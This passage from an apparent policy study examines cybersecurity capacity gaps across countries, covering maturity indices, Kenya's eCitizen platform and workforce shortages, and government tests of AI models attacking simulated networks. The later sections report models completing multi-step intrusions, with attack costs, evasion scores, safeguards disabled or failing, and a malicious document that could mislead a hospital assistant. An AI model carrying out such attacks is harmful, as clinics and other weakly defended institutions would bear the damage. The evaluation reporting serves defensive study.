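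They do this mainly through workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, and choose the stage based on how far the participants agree. Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, count more than 120 uses of the model in over 85 countries, and say that its scores now influence how donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars. This gives governments an incentive to appear capable, and perhaps also to appear in need of aid.

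Oxford assessed Bangladesh in 2018 and found it mostly at the start-up and formative stages, the lowest two. It also found that internet users had very little understanding of how companies and others handled their personal information online. In 2024, ITU placed Bangladesh in its top tier alongside the United Kingdom, which Oxford had placed mostly at the established and strategic stages in 2016. Bangladesh may have improved a great deal between the two assessments. It may also have gained most in the things ITU counts, such as laws and institutions, which a government can create faster than it can change practice in thousands of offices. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

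The Inter-American Development Bank's *2025 Cybersecurity Report* (2025) applied the Oxford model to 30 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Most now have a national strategy, but only 13 have the institutions, resources or coordination to carry it out effectively, so an index that counted only strategies would overstate the region's capacity. Only 9 have what they need to protect critical infrastructure, and attacks are already disrupting tax offices, ports and hospitals.

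The trend in cybersecurity capacity in Latin America and the Caribbean is more encouraging than the current level. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Third OAS–IDB Cybersecurity Report 2025 based on CMM published* states that the region has improved on all five dimensions since 2020 and that the gap between its countries has narrowed. This is one of the few signs of convergence in the data, but it covers only one region, which could still be falling behind the richest states.

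### A camera in Amman

Albayaydh and Flechais, who have both worked on Oxford assessments, argue in the September 2026 paper that national scores leave out much of the experience of the people they are supposed to describe. Their main example is Jordan, which has a data protection law, a national security strategy and a place in ITU's top tier. Earlier fieldwork in Jordanian homes, some of it their own, found that residents and visitors often did not know that connected devices were recording them. They had no practical way to find out what the devices collected and no accessible place to complain. Whoever bought and set up a camera controlled it, while children and domestic workers had little say.

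Albayaydh and Flechais call the distance between national institutions and this experience the *last-mile governance gap*. They point out that a country can reach a high stage for public awareness by running a national campaign, even if few people see or understand it.

To find out whether Jordan was unusual, they read 15 published Oxford country reports, covering places from Bhutan and the Gambia to Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Fourteen clearly described gaps in ordinary users' awareness, and the other partly did. Twelve described official reporting channels that people rarely used or had trouble finding. Even in Switzerland, which has well-developed institutions, users could be unsure where to report an incident because there were so many different authorities. No report fully examined who controls the devices within a household. The reports differed more on cost, which came up as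 a barrier in many of those on poorer countries but in neither the British nor the Swiss one.

The check is suggestive but fairly loose. Albayaydh and Flechais did not choose the 15 reports at random from the more than 20 they considered. An AI system first classified the contents, and the researchers then checked its work against the reports, but no second reader checked it independently.

Household privacy is also only loosely related to AI security capacity. A Jordanian bank could repel attackers very well while families nearby don't know what their cameras record. The criticism applies to institutions mainly because of how Oxford gathers its evidence. Its workshops bring together people who can speak about national bodies, and they probably miss technicians at provincial hospitals just as they miss domestic workers.

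Albayaydh and Flechais propose adding a short household survey to future assessments, along with a test in which someone poses as an ordinary complainant and counts the steps needed to lodge a complaint. Assessors could test institutions in a similar way, for example by sending a harmless test warning to a hundred hospitals and recording how many acted on it within a day. This would measure whether national capacity reaches the institutions that depend on it, which agreement among workshop participants cannot establish.

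### Access to models

Neither ITU nor Oxford has a separate category for access to capable AI models. The gap between countries appears much wider in AI development than in laws. Almost all frontier developers are in two countries, as the first section described, whereas 132 countries have a security strategy. A state can reach ITU's top tier and still depend completely on a foreign company for the model that searches its code for flaws.

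Oxford's centre is developing a tool to assess whether a country can withstand AI-related attacks. Sadie Creese, the centre's director, writes in the Inter-American Development Bank report that the centre has tried out a prototype. The prototype covers many of the same areas as the maturity model, including incident response, training and criminal justice, and also considers the market for defensive technology, including AI. Creese lists basic questions that remain open, such as which AI threats are already real rather than theoretical, and how people in different countries can get the defensive tools they need.

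General rankings of AI readiness are a poor substitute in the meantime. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven leading rankings that found average correlations of only 33% to 47% between them. The same country could therefore look well prepared in one ranking and badly behind in another.

### What the machines show

Internet scans do not rely on self-reporting. A researcher's program contacts many internet addresses and records what responds, often including the software version and whether encryption works. The same method finds both AI servers that accept requests from anyone and old mail servers that have missed two years of patches.

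ITU publishes some results of this kind from Dreamlab Technologies, a security company. One set concerns the domain name system, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a machine. An attacker who forges the system's reply can send a bank's customers to a fake site. An extension called DNSSEC lets computers check that a reply is genuine. The table compares its use in November 2023 with ITU's scores. (The Commonwealth of Independent States here means Russia and eight other former Soviet republics.)

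| Region | Countries in the ITU index | Countries in the top tier | Use of DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44 | 5 | 0.43% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 38 | 11 | 1.52% |
| Europe | 46 | 20 | 11.28% |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 9 | 0 | 13.13% |

Europe's figure for DNSSEC use is 26 times Africa's, a far larger gap than any in the surveys. But use is highest in the one region with no country in ITU's top tier, and very low in Asia and the Pacific, which has eleven. At the level of whole regions, good national scores therefore do not predict measured DNSSEC use.

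But DNSSEC is only one precaution, and a large provider can switch it on for all its customers at once, which could raise a region's figure sharply without making any hospital more capable. For email, however, between 14% and 35% of mail services in each region had no encryption or weak encryption, so the share in the worst region was only two and a half times that in the best. No region had more than 4.6% of its mail services using the recommended set-up. This evidence suggests that email is poorly protected in rich countries too, and that most of the problem is not a gap between countries.

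Counts of exposed machines are easy to misread when comparing countries. Suppose one country has 50,000 servers, of which 1,000 lack an important patch, and another has 2,000 servers, of which 200 lack it. The first country has five times as many unpatched servers, but they make up only 2% of its total, compared with 10% in the second. Someone deciding where to send help needs these percentages, although the count matters to an attacker looking for any way in.

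Scans also attribute flaws to the country where a server is located, even if the institution responsible for it is elsewhere. If the ministry in the second country rents its chatbot's server in Virginia, a scan will count any flaw against the United States. A state with hardly any data centres can appear to have few exposed AI servers simply because its institutions host their systems abroad. To measure capacity, researchers would have to trace each server to the organisation responsible for it, which is much slower than scanning.

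Infection rates from antivirus companies are incomplete in a similar way, because the companies count malicious software only on machines that run their products. The data leave out people who cannot afford those products or who use unlicensed copies of other software, and these may well be the people with the most infections.

### Wealth gets in the way

The most important question about these scores is whether countries with more capacity suffer less harm. A simple comparison can give the wrong answer, because richer countries have more capacity but also more people and services online for criminals to attack.

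Comparing infections per resident can make a better-defended country look more dangerous because more of its people are online. Suppose 80 of every 100 people in one country use the internet, and each user has a 5% chance of an infection in a given year. In a second country, 20 of every 100 people are online, and each has a 10% chance. The first country would have 4 infections per 100 residents and the second would have 2, even though users in the first are half as likely to be infected.

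Dividing by the number of internet users solves that problem but doesn't account for wealth. People in rich countries tend to have newer phones that still receive updates, and their employers can pay for backups, so they may suffer fewer infections per user even if their government has done nothing about security. Wealth is then a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both capacity and harm and can make them correlate when neither causes the other.

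Albayaydh and Flechais describe a study of 78 nations in which Creese, Dutton and Esteve-González examined why regions differ on the culture and society dimension of the Oxford scores. Most of the difference came from countries' level of development and scale of internet use rather than from regional culture. A poor country's low score may therefore largely reflect its poverty and the smaller share of its people who are online.

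Researchers can adjust for this by comparing countries with similar incomes and internet use, but few countries combine low income with high capacity or the reverse. Rwanda, Tanzania and Bangladesh would be especially informative because ITU places all three in its top tier. For these countries, though, it is especially important to know whether a yes on the questionnaire reflects a working team or only a decree establishing one. If their scores are inflated, a study could find no benefit from capacity because they had little of it.

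Harm can also lead to greater capacity. Organisations spend more after an attack, as Murphy and Stone noted, and governments probably do the same. A country that set up its response team the year after a disaster will have both a better score and a worse record than its neighbours. Following the same countries over many years would help show which came first, but only if the scoring stayed the same, and ITU changed its questions and weights between its last two editions.

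Estimates of economic loss have all of these problems. The World Economic Forum, citing a 2024 World Bank review, reports that reducing major cyber incidents could raise income per person in developing economies by 1.5%. For a country with an average income of $4,000, that would be $60 per person per year. This is the benefit of having fewer incidents. To work out the return on a training programme or a response team, a finance ministry would also need to know how many incidents the programme or team prevents.

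### Confidence in the Middle East and Latin America

The World Economic Forum asked survey respondents how confident they were that the country where they worked was ready for a major cyber incident affecting critical infrastructure. In the Middle East and North Africa, 84% were confident, compared with 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 71-point difference. Even with only 40 randomly chosen respondents in each region, the usual margin of error would be about 11 points either way.

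Part of the difference is probably real. The top tier of ITU's index includes 8 of the 22 Arab states, among them Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but only Brazil among the 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. The finding that just 9 of 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries can protect their critical infrastructure also gives people there good reason to doubt their governments.

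Ten of the 22 Arab states, including Yemen, Iraq and Lebanon, are in ITU's bottom two tiers, which hardly fits with 84% confidence across the region. The World Economic Forum thanks 14 organisations, including Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority, for contributing to the survey, but doesn't explain what they contributed. If the authority helped to find respondents, Saudi organisations could make up a large share of the regional sample, and the 84% would be a better guide to one rich state with an active security programme than to Yemen. Executives may also hesitate to criticise an authority that regulates them.

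North America is the best test of whether confidence follows capacity, because the United States is in ITU's top tier and Canada is one tier below. Yet fewer than half of respondents there were confident in their country's preparedness, as in every other region except the Middle East and North Africa. Confidence was very low in Latin America, even though the region's maturity scores had been rising for five years.

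The 84% and the 13% mostly measure confidence, though they also reflect some real difference in capacity. A government that treated them as a measure of capacity might send aid to the countries with the most candid executives rather than those with the least capacity. Public-sector respondents, whose colleagues would have to run much of the response to a major attack, were markedly less confident in their countries' preparedness.

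## Field studies and budget records: why the gap persists

ITU places Kenya in its top tier, and the country has had a national incident response team since 2014. Yet in November 2025 attackers defaced or knocked out the websites of State House and several ministries. Audits, budget requests and interviews can explain how both are true, which a national score can't, because they follow the work inside particular institutions. But they are a poor guide to how common each problem is. Auditors look for faults, and a country whose auditor publishes them will look worse than one whose auditor keeps them secret.

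### Twenty million warnings

If a widely used software component turned out to be unsafe, Kenya's national response team, which is part of the telecommunications regulator, would warn everyone in Kenya who might have it. The team issued 20,581,754 advisories between January and March 2026, according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Cybersecurity Report* (2026). That is about 159 a minute, so software must have sent nearly all of them, and an urgent one can easily get lost. The team issued 13.2 million in the same months of 2025, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya reels under 2.5 billion cyber-attacks in three months*.

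The team's list of attackers' main targets includes Log4j, a free software component that records what a program is doing. Its maintainers published a fix for a very dangerous flaw in December 2021. Attacks on Log4j four years later don't prove that Kenyan systems still have the flaw, since attackers can try every address on the internet for almost nothing. But the Communications Authority of Kenya attributes much of what it detects to poor patching, default passwords, outdated systems and too little investment in new ones. The authority was still telling organisations to switch off SSL 3.0, an encryption method that internet engineers retired in 2015.

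Suppose the unsafe component is inside eCitizen, the website Kenyans use for more than 5,000 government services. Somebody has to find the component, and somebody with the authority and the passwords has to install the fix. Kenya's Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, found it unclear who that would be.

Webmasters Kenya, a local company, built eCitizen under a contract with the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank. The corporation gave the contracts and source code to Kenya's Treasury in 2017. In January 2023 the ICT Ministry signed a new handover agreement with Webmasters. The Kenyan newspaper *Nation* reports that nobody explained to the auditors how control had gone back to the company. An executive order that year divided responsibility between the Interior Ministry and the Treasury, but no law backs the arrangement and no single body oversees the whole platform, according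 to allAfrica's *Sh10.8bn eCitizen Black Hole*. The Standard's *Hand over eCitizen platform to State, Auditor General recommends* reports Gathungu's recommendations that Webmasters should give up control and that officials should review and approve every change to the system. Until then, even a Treasury official who read the warning within minutes could still have to ask Webmasters to act on it.

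Gathungu's report for the year to June 2023 also noted that eCitizen had no secondary backup site and no approved plan for keeping services running. An attack disrupted eCitizen days into the next financial year. Officials probably did not have the report yet, because auditors report on a year after it ends, although the *Nation* presents it as a warning they ignored. They did have earlier reports from the Auditor-General's office, which had been criticising weak state systems since 2018.

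### Specialists who can leave

Kenyan universities produce about 1,500 cybersecurity graduates a year, while the field has an estimated 45,000 jobs, according to an industry study reported by Radio Generation. People without such a degree presumably hold many of those jobs already, but filling all 45,000 with new graduates would take thirty years even if nobody quit.

Some specialists leave the profession or the country. If one in ten left each year (a made-up rate), 1,500 graduates a year could sustain a workforce of only 15,000, because at that size departures would equal arrivals. Halving the departure rate would raise the ceiling to 30,000, as would doubling the number of graduates. A training programme that ignores departures can therefore run for decades without filling the posts.

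A civil servant trained in security has several ways to leave government, and one is to join a bank. Ministries tend to pay by grade, so they can't offer a security analyst much more than anyone else of the same seniority, but a bank can. Banks also save their own money when they prevent a theft. Kenyan banks lost 1.59 billion shillings to hackers in 2024, according to central bank figures in the *Nation*. A ministry saves much less by preventing a breach, since most of the harm falls on citizens.

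Foreign employers can also outbid the bank, and with remote work the analyst doesn't have to emigrate. It is hard to establish how often this happens. Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI* gives only an impression, that scarce expertise "can leave as quickly as it arrives". Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, cites estimates of Africa's AI workforce from 5,000 to 62,000 people, a twelvefold range that would make it difficult to measure how many have left.

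Small institutions also struggle because some security work doesn't shrink with the institution. Keeping one person at a monitoring desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before holidays and about five in practice. A large bank can spread the cost over millions of customers, but a rural water company can't. In the year to June 2024, Gathungu's auditors found weak IT policies and controls at 13 Kenyan water companies, and no IT policy at 39 of the funds that pay for local projects in parliamentary constituencies.

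### Tools built for somebody else

Suppliers often charge similar prices everywhere. Suppose a hospital with 500 staff pays $40 per employee each year for software that monitors its computers for break-ins. The $20,000 bill may be a small fraction of one analyst's salary in a rich country and more than an analyst's salary in a poor one. If the poor country's currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the bill rises by a quarter in local currency.

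Computing power is even scarcer. Okolo cites a UN Development Programme analysis in which about 1% of African AI researchers had the necessary processors on site and another 4% could pay for limited cloud access. The other 95% relied on free or shared services. These figures cover researchers, not hospital technicians, but a hospital would need similar machines to run a large open-weight model on its own premises.

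Free services can require users to give up data. Tech Policy Press' *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah* quotes a workshop participant on services that Kenyans need: "we can't pay for them, so we pay for them with data". A university or NGO that pastes its network records into a free chatbot to look for an intruder may be making the same trade and revealing how its network is defended.

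Some tools would be of little use even if they were free. A program that flags unusual logins needs months of saved records to learn what normal logins look like, and many small offices keep none. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in AI security research. Researchers often assume that they can test offline and see inside the model, while the operators of power grids and hospitals have to keep old equipment running around the clock, with models that a supplier controls. A hospital, for example, can't shut down its ward system for a week to test whether a defensive tool breaks it.

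### Five offices for one warning

Kenya doesn't lack security institutions. At least five have some claim to deal with the warning about the unsafe component:

| Body | Role | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| National response team | Coordinates the response to attacks | Launched in 2014 |
| National Computer and Cybercrimes Coordination Committee | "National authority responsible for all cybersecurity matters" | 2018 cybercrime law |
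| Communications regulator's operations centre | Covers telecoms and ICT companies | 2024 regulations |
| National Cybersecurity Agency | Coordinates national policy and incident response, audits critical systems | Presidential order, May 2026 |
| SecureKE | Sells or shares monitoring and response services | Launched in November 2026 |

The description of the committee comes from the Government of Kenya's *National Cybersecurity Strategy*. Techweez (2025) reported in April 2025, before the last two bodies existed, that KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy group, considered this fragmentation a major problem. The new agency could reduce the fragmentation if it takes over some of the others' work, but it could also become one more office they have to coordinate with.

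The government asked Parliament for 4 billion shillings to set up the agency, according to Kamau (2026), in *Ruto Government Unveils Ksh4 Billion Plan to Protect Kenya Online*. That is two and a half times what Kenyan banks lost to hackers in 2024. With that money, the agency could buy a building and equipment within a year, but at first it will have to recruit most of its staff from the country's existing specialists, perhaps from the four other bodies. It also plans to train new ones.

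Countries also pass laws before they have the staff to enforce them. Kenya passed its main cybercrime law in 2018, but police and prosecutors still faced technical, legal and jurisdictional hurdles in using it eight years later, the head of the coordination committee wrote in the Office of the Director of Public Prosecutions' *Rapid Reference Guide on Investigation and Prosecution of Offences* (2026). Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's first data protection commissioner, had to build an office from nothing after Parliament created the post. When her staff first wrote to institutions about their handling of personal data, some asked who she was, she recalled in allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). When she left after six years, the office still lacked the legal powers it wanted to pursue cases abroad, where many of the companies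 that hold Kenyans' data are based.

### AI that nobody ordered

Institutions usually assess a product when they buy it, so they miss any AI that the supplier adds later. A hospital might carefully check its patient records software before buying it, and a later update might then add an assistant that summarises doctors' notes. Because the update isn't a new purchase, the hospital wouldn't check where the notes go or whether a malicious document could mislead the assistant.

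The hospital could refuse all updates until someone has examined them, but that would delay the security patches they contain. The insurer in the Datefold example could hold updates back because it had people to decide which were urgent. A hospital with one technician has to either install every update unexamined or fall behind on all of them.

Staff also bring in AI themselves. Thapa and colleagues call unapproved use *shadow AI* and warn that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they develop ways to assess it. This happens in ministries too. Moloto (2026), in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty*, describes a scandal in which South African officials used AI to draft policy and the AI made things up. This was an embarrassment rather than a break-in, but an official who can put invented material into a policy without anyone checking can probably also paste a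 confidential file into a chatbot.

### The same warning in New South Wales

Australia's richest state by output has plenty of specialists and a written security policy for its public bodies. A hypothetical small agency there has two IT staff and a licensing system supplied by an outside company. On Monday morning, one of the two staff reads the warning about the unsafe component. She can't see inside the licensing system, so she emails the company to ask whether it contains the component. By Friday she still has no answer, and the contract doesn't require the company to keep an inventory or answer by a set day.

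The agency is imaginary, but auditors have found similar difficulties in real ones. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Report snapshot* (2025) describes limited oversight of outside suppliers and gaps in agencies' protective measures. It also describes a lack of independent checks on agencies' reports of their own compliance, and a risk that combining those reports would hide weak agencies. The imaginary agency could therefore rate itself as compliant, and nobody reading the state's totals would see a reason to send help.

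In this example the warning gets further than it would at eCitizen, because everyone knows who runs the licensing system, and the agency can ask a larger department for a contractor to block the most dangerous connections while it waits. But the warning still gets stuck at a similar point, with a supplier that controls a system the public body can't inspect. A rich state can have this problem too, because having more money doesn't change the terms of a contract signed years ago.

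Small bodies also learn slowly from each other's mistakes. Kansas has its auditors test the IT security of selected state and local bodies, but keeps the individual reports confidential because publishing them could help attackers. The public gets periodic summaries, such as the Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *2-Year Summary of Security Controls in Selected State and Local Entities* (2026). This secrecy is sensible, but it means that a county can't find out that its neighbour had the same fault in the same product.

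### The volunteer at the other end

Both the Kenyan ministry and the Australian agency are waiting for a fix that may have to come from a volunteer. Log4j's maintainers, for example, worked on it around other jobs. Their first fix, in December 2021, was incomplete, and they released three more within three weeks. Careful users had to repeat the update each time, and anyone who took a month to install the first fix was by then three versions behind.

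Suppose a volunteer maintainer has six hours a week, and needs two to check a report of a flaw and four more to write and test a fix. One genuine flaw a week takes all her time. If AI tools make it easy for strangers to send four reports a week, she needs eight hours just to check them, so unchecked reports pile up, with the genuine flaw somewhere among them. Living in a rich country doesn't help her much. A salary would help if she wanted to give up her job for it, and so would a second maintainer she trusted. Volunteers have no payroll or annual audit, so there is much less field evidence about them than about ministries.

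### Shortage or dependence

Officials in Nairobi mostly attribute the gap to a shortage of resources. At the launch of SecureKE, John Tanui, the senior civil servant responsible for ICT, said that many organisations lack the financial and technical resources for their own monitoring centres, according to allAfrica's *Government Seeks Stronger Cybersecurity Coordination As Digital Threats Rise* (2026). The evidence from the water companies and the graduate numbers fits this view, as does Zawya's point that digital investment competes with debt payments, public wages and basic services. If the officials are right, more money and trained people would gradually close the gap.

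Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University, who has studied Kenya's digital infrastructure, thinks the diagnosis is incomplete. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) calls the faith in training a "skills fix". Foreign technology companies help run the courses, which teach what foreign employers want, and many trainees end up in lower-value work such as labelling data. Chinese companies build much of the infrastructure and American companies own most of the platforms, so a country can train thousands of people without gaining any more control over the systems they work on.

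Jili's *Digital Infrastructure, China, and the Reorganization of Dependency* traces this back to the 1990s, when Kenya broke up its state telephone monopoly. The monopoly was short of money but had more than 180 exchanges and staff who ran them. After the breakup, the state bought systems instead of building them. Huawei opened a Nairobi office in 1998 with fewer than ten employees and soon worked with the state-owned Telkom Kenya on a 450-million-shilling platform for prepaid calls. By 2004 it had a $34 million contract to upgrade the same platform. Jili calls the result *operational dependency*, in which a state gains new capabilities from a system it does not fully control.

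The upgrade contract is weaker evidence than it looks. Telkom may have had no practical alternative, or it may have liked the first system and wanted a bigger one. Telling which would require knowing who else bid and what switching would have cost. Kenya also benefited from Huawei's projects, which Jili accepts extended services and technical ability. Wu, in *Beyond Dominance*, argues for a more nuanced picture of Chinese firms' role in Kenya's digital transformation. Other suppliers are not always available. Akwagyiram (2026) reports in *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* that a planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya, backed by Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42, will not go ahead.

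The eCitizen case complicates Jili's argument in another way, because Webmasters is Kenyan. The state lost control of its most important website to a local company, through unclear agreements and divided ministries. Much of what went wrong would have gone wrong with any supplier, though foreign ownership does add risks. Kassait called negotiations with multinationals "lopsided" for a country that relies on other countries' infrastructure. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that advanced chips, frontier models and cloud systems can stay under American control even in data centres built abroad, so Washington can restrict them, as it did with two models in June 2026.

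Weak institutions may matter more than the cause either side favours. Several of the eCitizen remedies would cost little, including a law that names one responsible body, a record of changes and a written recovery plan. Parliament could have pressed for them. *Auditor-General slams MPs for sleeping on the job as audits pile* (Ngugi, 2025) reports that Gathungu's office had sent Parliament 2,746 financial audit reports and 63 performance audits, and complained that it left dozens of critical ones unexamined. Byaruhanga, writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA, similarly argues that Kenya needs accountable institutions more than it needs new AI laws.

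The shortage of engineers and the dependence on suppliers also reinforce each other. An office with no engineer is likely to sign a contract that leaves the passwords and source code with the supplier. The supplier's staff then do all the maintenance, so nobody in the office learns how the system works, and the next contract has similar terms. Extra money can break this cycle or prolong it. A water company that spends a grant on two engineers and a contract that gives it the source code will need the supplier less each year. Spending the grant on a monitoring service that only the supplier can operate would make the company safer immediately, but it would lose that protection when the grant ends.

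Kenya's new agency and SecureKE will test both accounts. If shortage is the main cause, the institutions that use them should start patching faster within a few years. On Jili's account, it also matters whether those institutions can read their own security records, install a fix without asking permission, and change suppliers without starting over.

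## Controlled tests: what AI models do for attackers and defenders

An office with one technician might gain more from AI than a large bank, because so much of its security work is undone. It might also fall further behind, because attackers might gain more than either institution. These effects are hard to separate in field studies because institutions also differ in money, contracts and staff. In a controlled test, researchers keep the target and the budget the same and change only the model, or only whether a person has access to one.

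### How a simulated network works

A *cyber range* is a simulated network that experts build as a target. Researchers give a model a goal and a spending limit, then leave it to plan an attack and recover from its own mistakes. Many of the results below come from a range called The Last Ones, which AISI built to resemble a small company's network. It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, such as finding a password or taking over another machine. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

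A model usually gets ten attempts, each limited to 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. The researchers report the average number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions. A model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time and could not retry would finish all 32 steps in only 3% of attempts. At 95% it would finish in 19%, and at 98% in 52%. Real models can try again after a failure, but a small gain in reliability can still turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does.

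AISI's researchers also found that models did much better on some tests when allowed more tokens, and warned against treating any single result as a precise measure of capability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### From half an attack to a whole one

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 on AI models' progress in a simulated attack on a company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from eighteen months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack. The models did badly at reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. They were also noisy enough that a security team could have spotted them fairly easily.

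In April, Claude Mythos Preview, a model by the American developer Anthropic, became the first to complete an attack on The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

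Those were all closed models. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company released the model's weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times.

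One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap. The evaluators also switched off the safeguards that customers would encounter in the closed models, to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards stayed on but did not prevent it from attacking.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages into working attacks. The leading closed models managed to run code of their choice in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that *distillation*, training one model on another's answers, may be the reason. If Kimi K3 was trained this way, it may have had few examples of attacks to learn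 from, because closed models usually refuse to write them.

This difference matters for trailing-edge organisations. An attacker may need a new exploit to enter a well-maintained network, but a poorly maintained one often has old flaws and weak passwords. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. It was therefore a danger to weakly defended organisations, such as a clinic, before it was much of a danger to better-defended ones, such as a bank.

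### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones has a route that its designers left open on purpose. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with no such route. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and follows many standard defensive practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

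| Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both successful models invented approaches, tested them and built their own tools, something AISI had not seen before in its ranges. This casts doubt on Woodward and Rogoyski's conclusion, earlier in the year, that AI exploits existing gaps and "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". But a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The models had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, so the test is stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one.

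The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found that it could not break into fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 52% for *evasion*, the ability to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though the newer model was better at finding and exploiting flaws. Being easy to detect hinders an attacker only if someone is monitoring for intrusions, and nobody was doing that at the health department in the Datefold example.

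### What a range leaves out

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no team watching and responding. Such a team might have disconnected a machine in the first hour, so the results probably overstate the danger to well-staffed institutions. They overstate it much less for an office where nobody would notice an attack for two weeks.

Real networks also have staff who reuse passwords, forgotten cloud accounts, and old machines that no current employee understands. Zero Energy had no real users or cloud systems and was smaller than most company networks. The added complexity of a real network gives an attacker more ways in but also makes it harder to navigate, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

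Slow patching makes real networks easier targets than a carefully built test range, because a clinic that patches late keeps accumulating new flaws, while the range's flaws don't change during the test. A model that failed on Zero Energy might therefore succeed against the clinic's network.

High scores also haven't led directly to disasters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's general release. Safeguards may have worked, or criminals may be slow to change their methods. The NCSC did observe a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September.

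The ranges may also understate what the models can do. AISI calls its results a floor, since a model that succeeds every time could probably complete a harder task. Zero Energy can still distinguish weaker models, but it can no longer measure the gaps between the best ones. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described the same problem in July.

### How long restricted access buys

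If a developer lets only selected defenders use a new model, attackers must wait until an open-weight model catches up. Researchers estimate the wait by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. The table lists such pairs from two AISI publications, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026).

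| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Three newer ranges | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 4 months, or 5 to the release of its weights |

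AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure using a different measure and a different open model. The newest match, between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, rests on so few runs that either model could be considerably better than the other. On one of the ranges, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 2 of 10 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

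OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. Adding four to seven months puts the arrival of an open-weight model that can break into a network like Zero Energy between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could arrive sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra can already break into such a network. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models in 2027.

Institutions without access are protected for less time than the full lag. They benefit only if someone with access fixes the software they run during the lag, and only once they install the fix. Suppose an approved team takes a month to find a flaw in a hospital records system, and the supplier takes another month to write and release a patch. That leaves two to five months of the lag for hospitals and clinics to install it. A clinic that needs four months will be safe if the lag is seven months, but exposed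 for two months if the lag is four.

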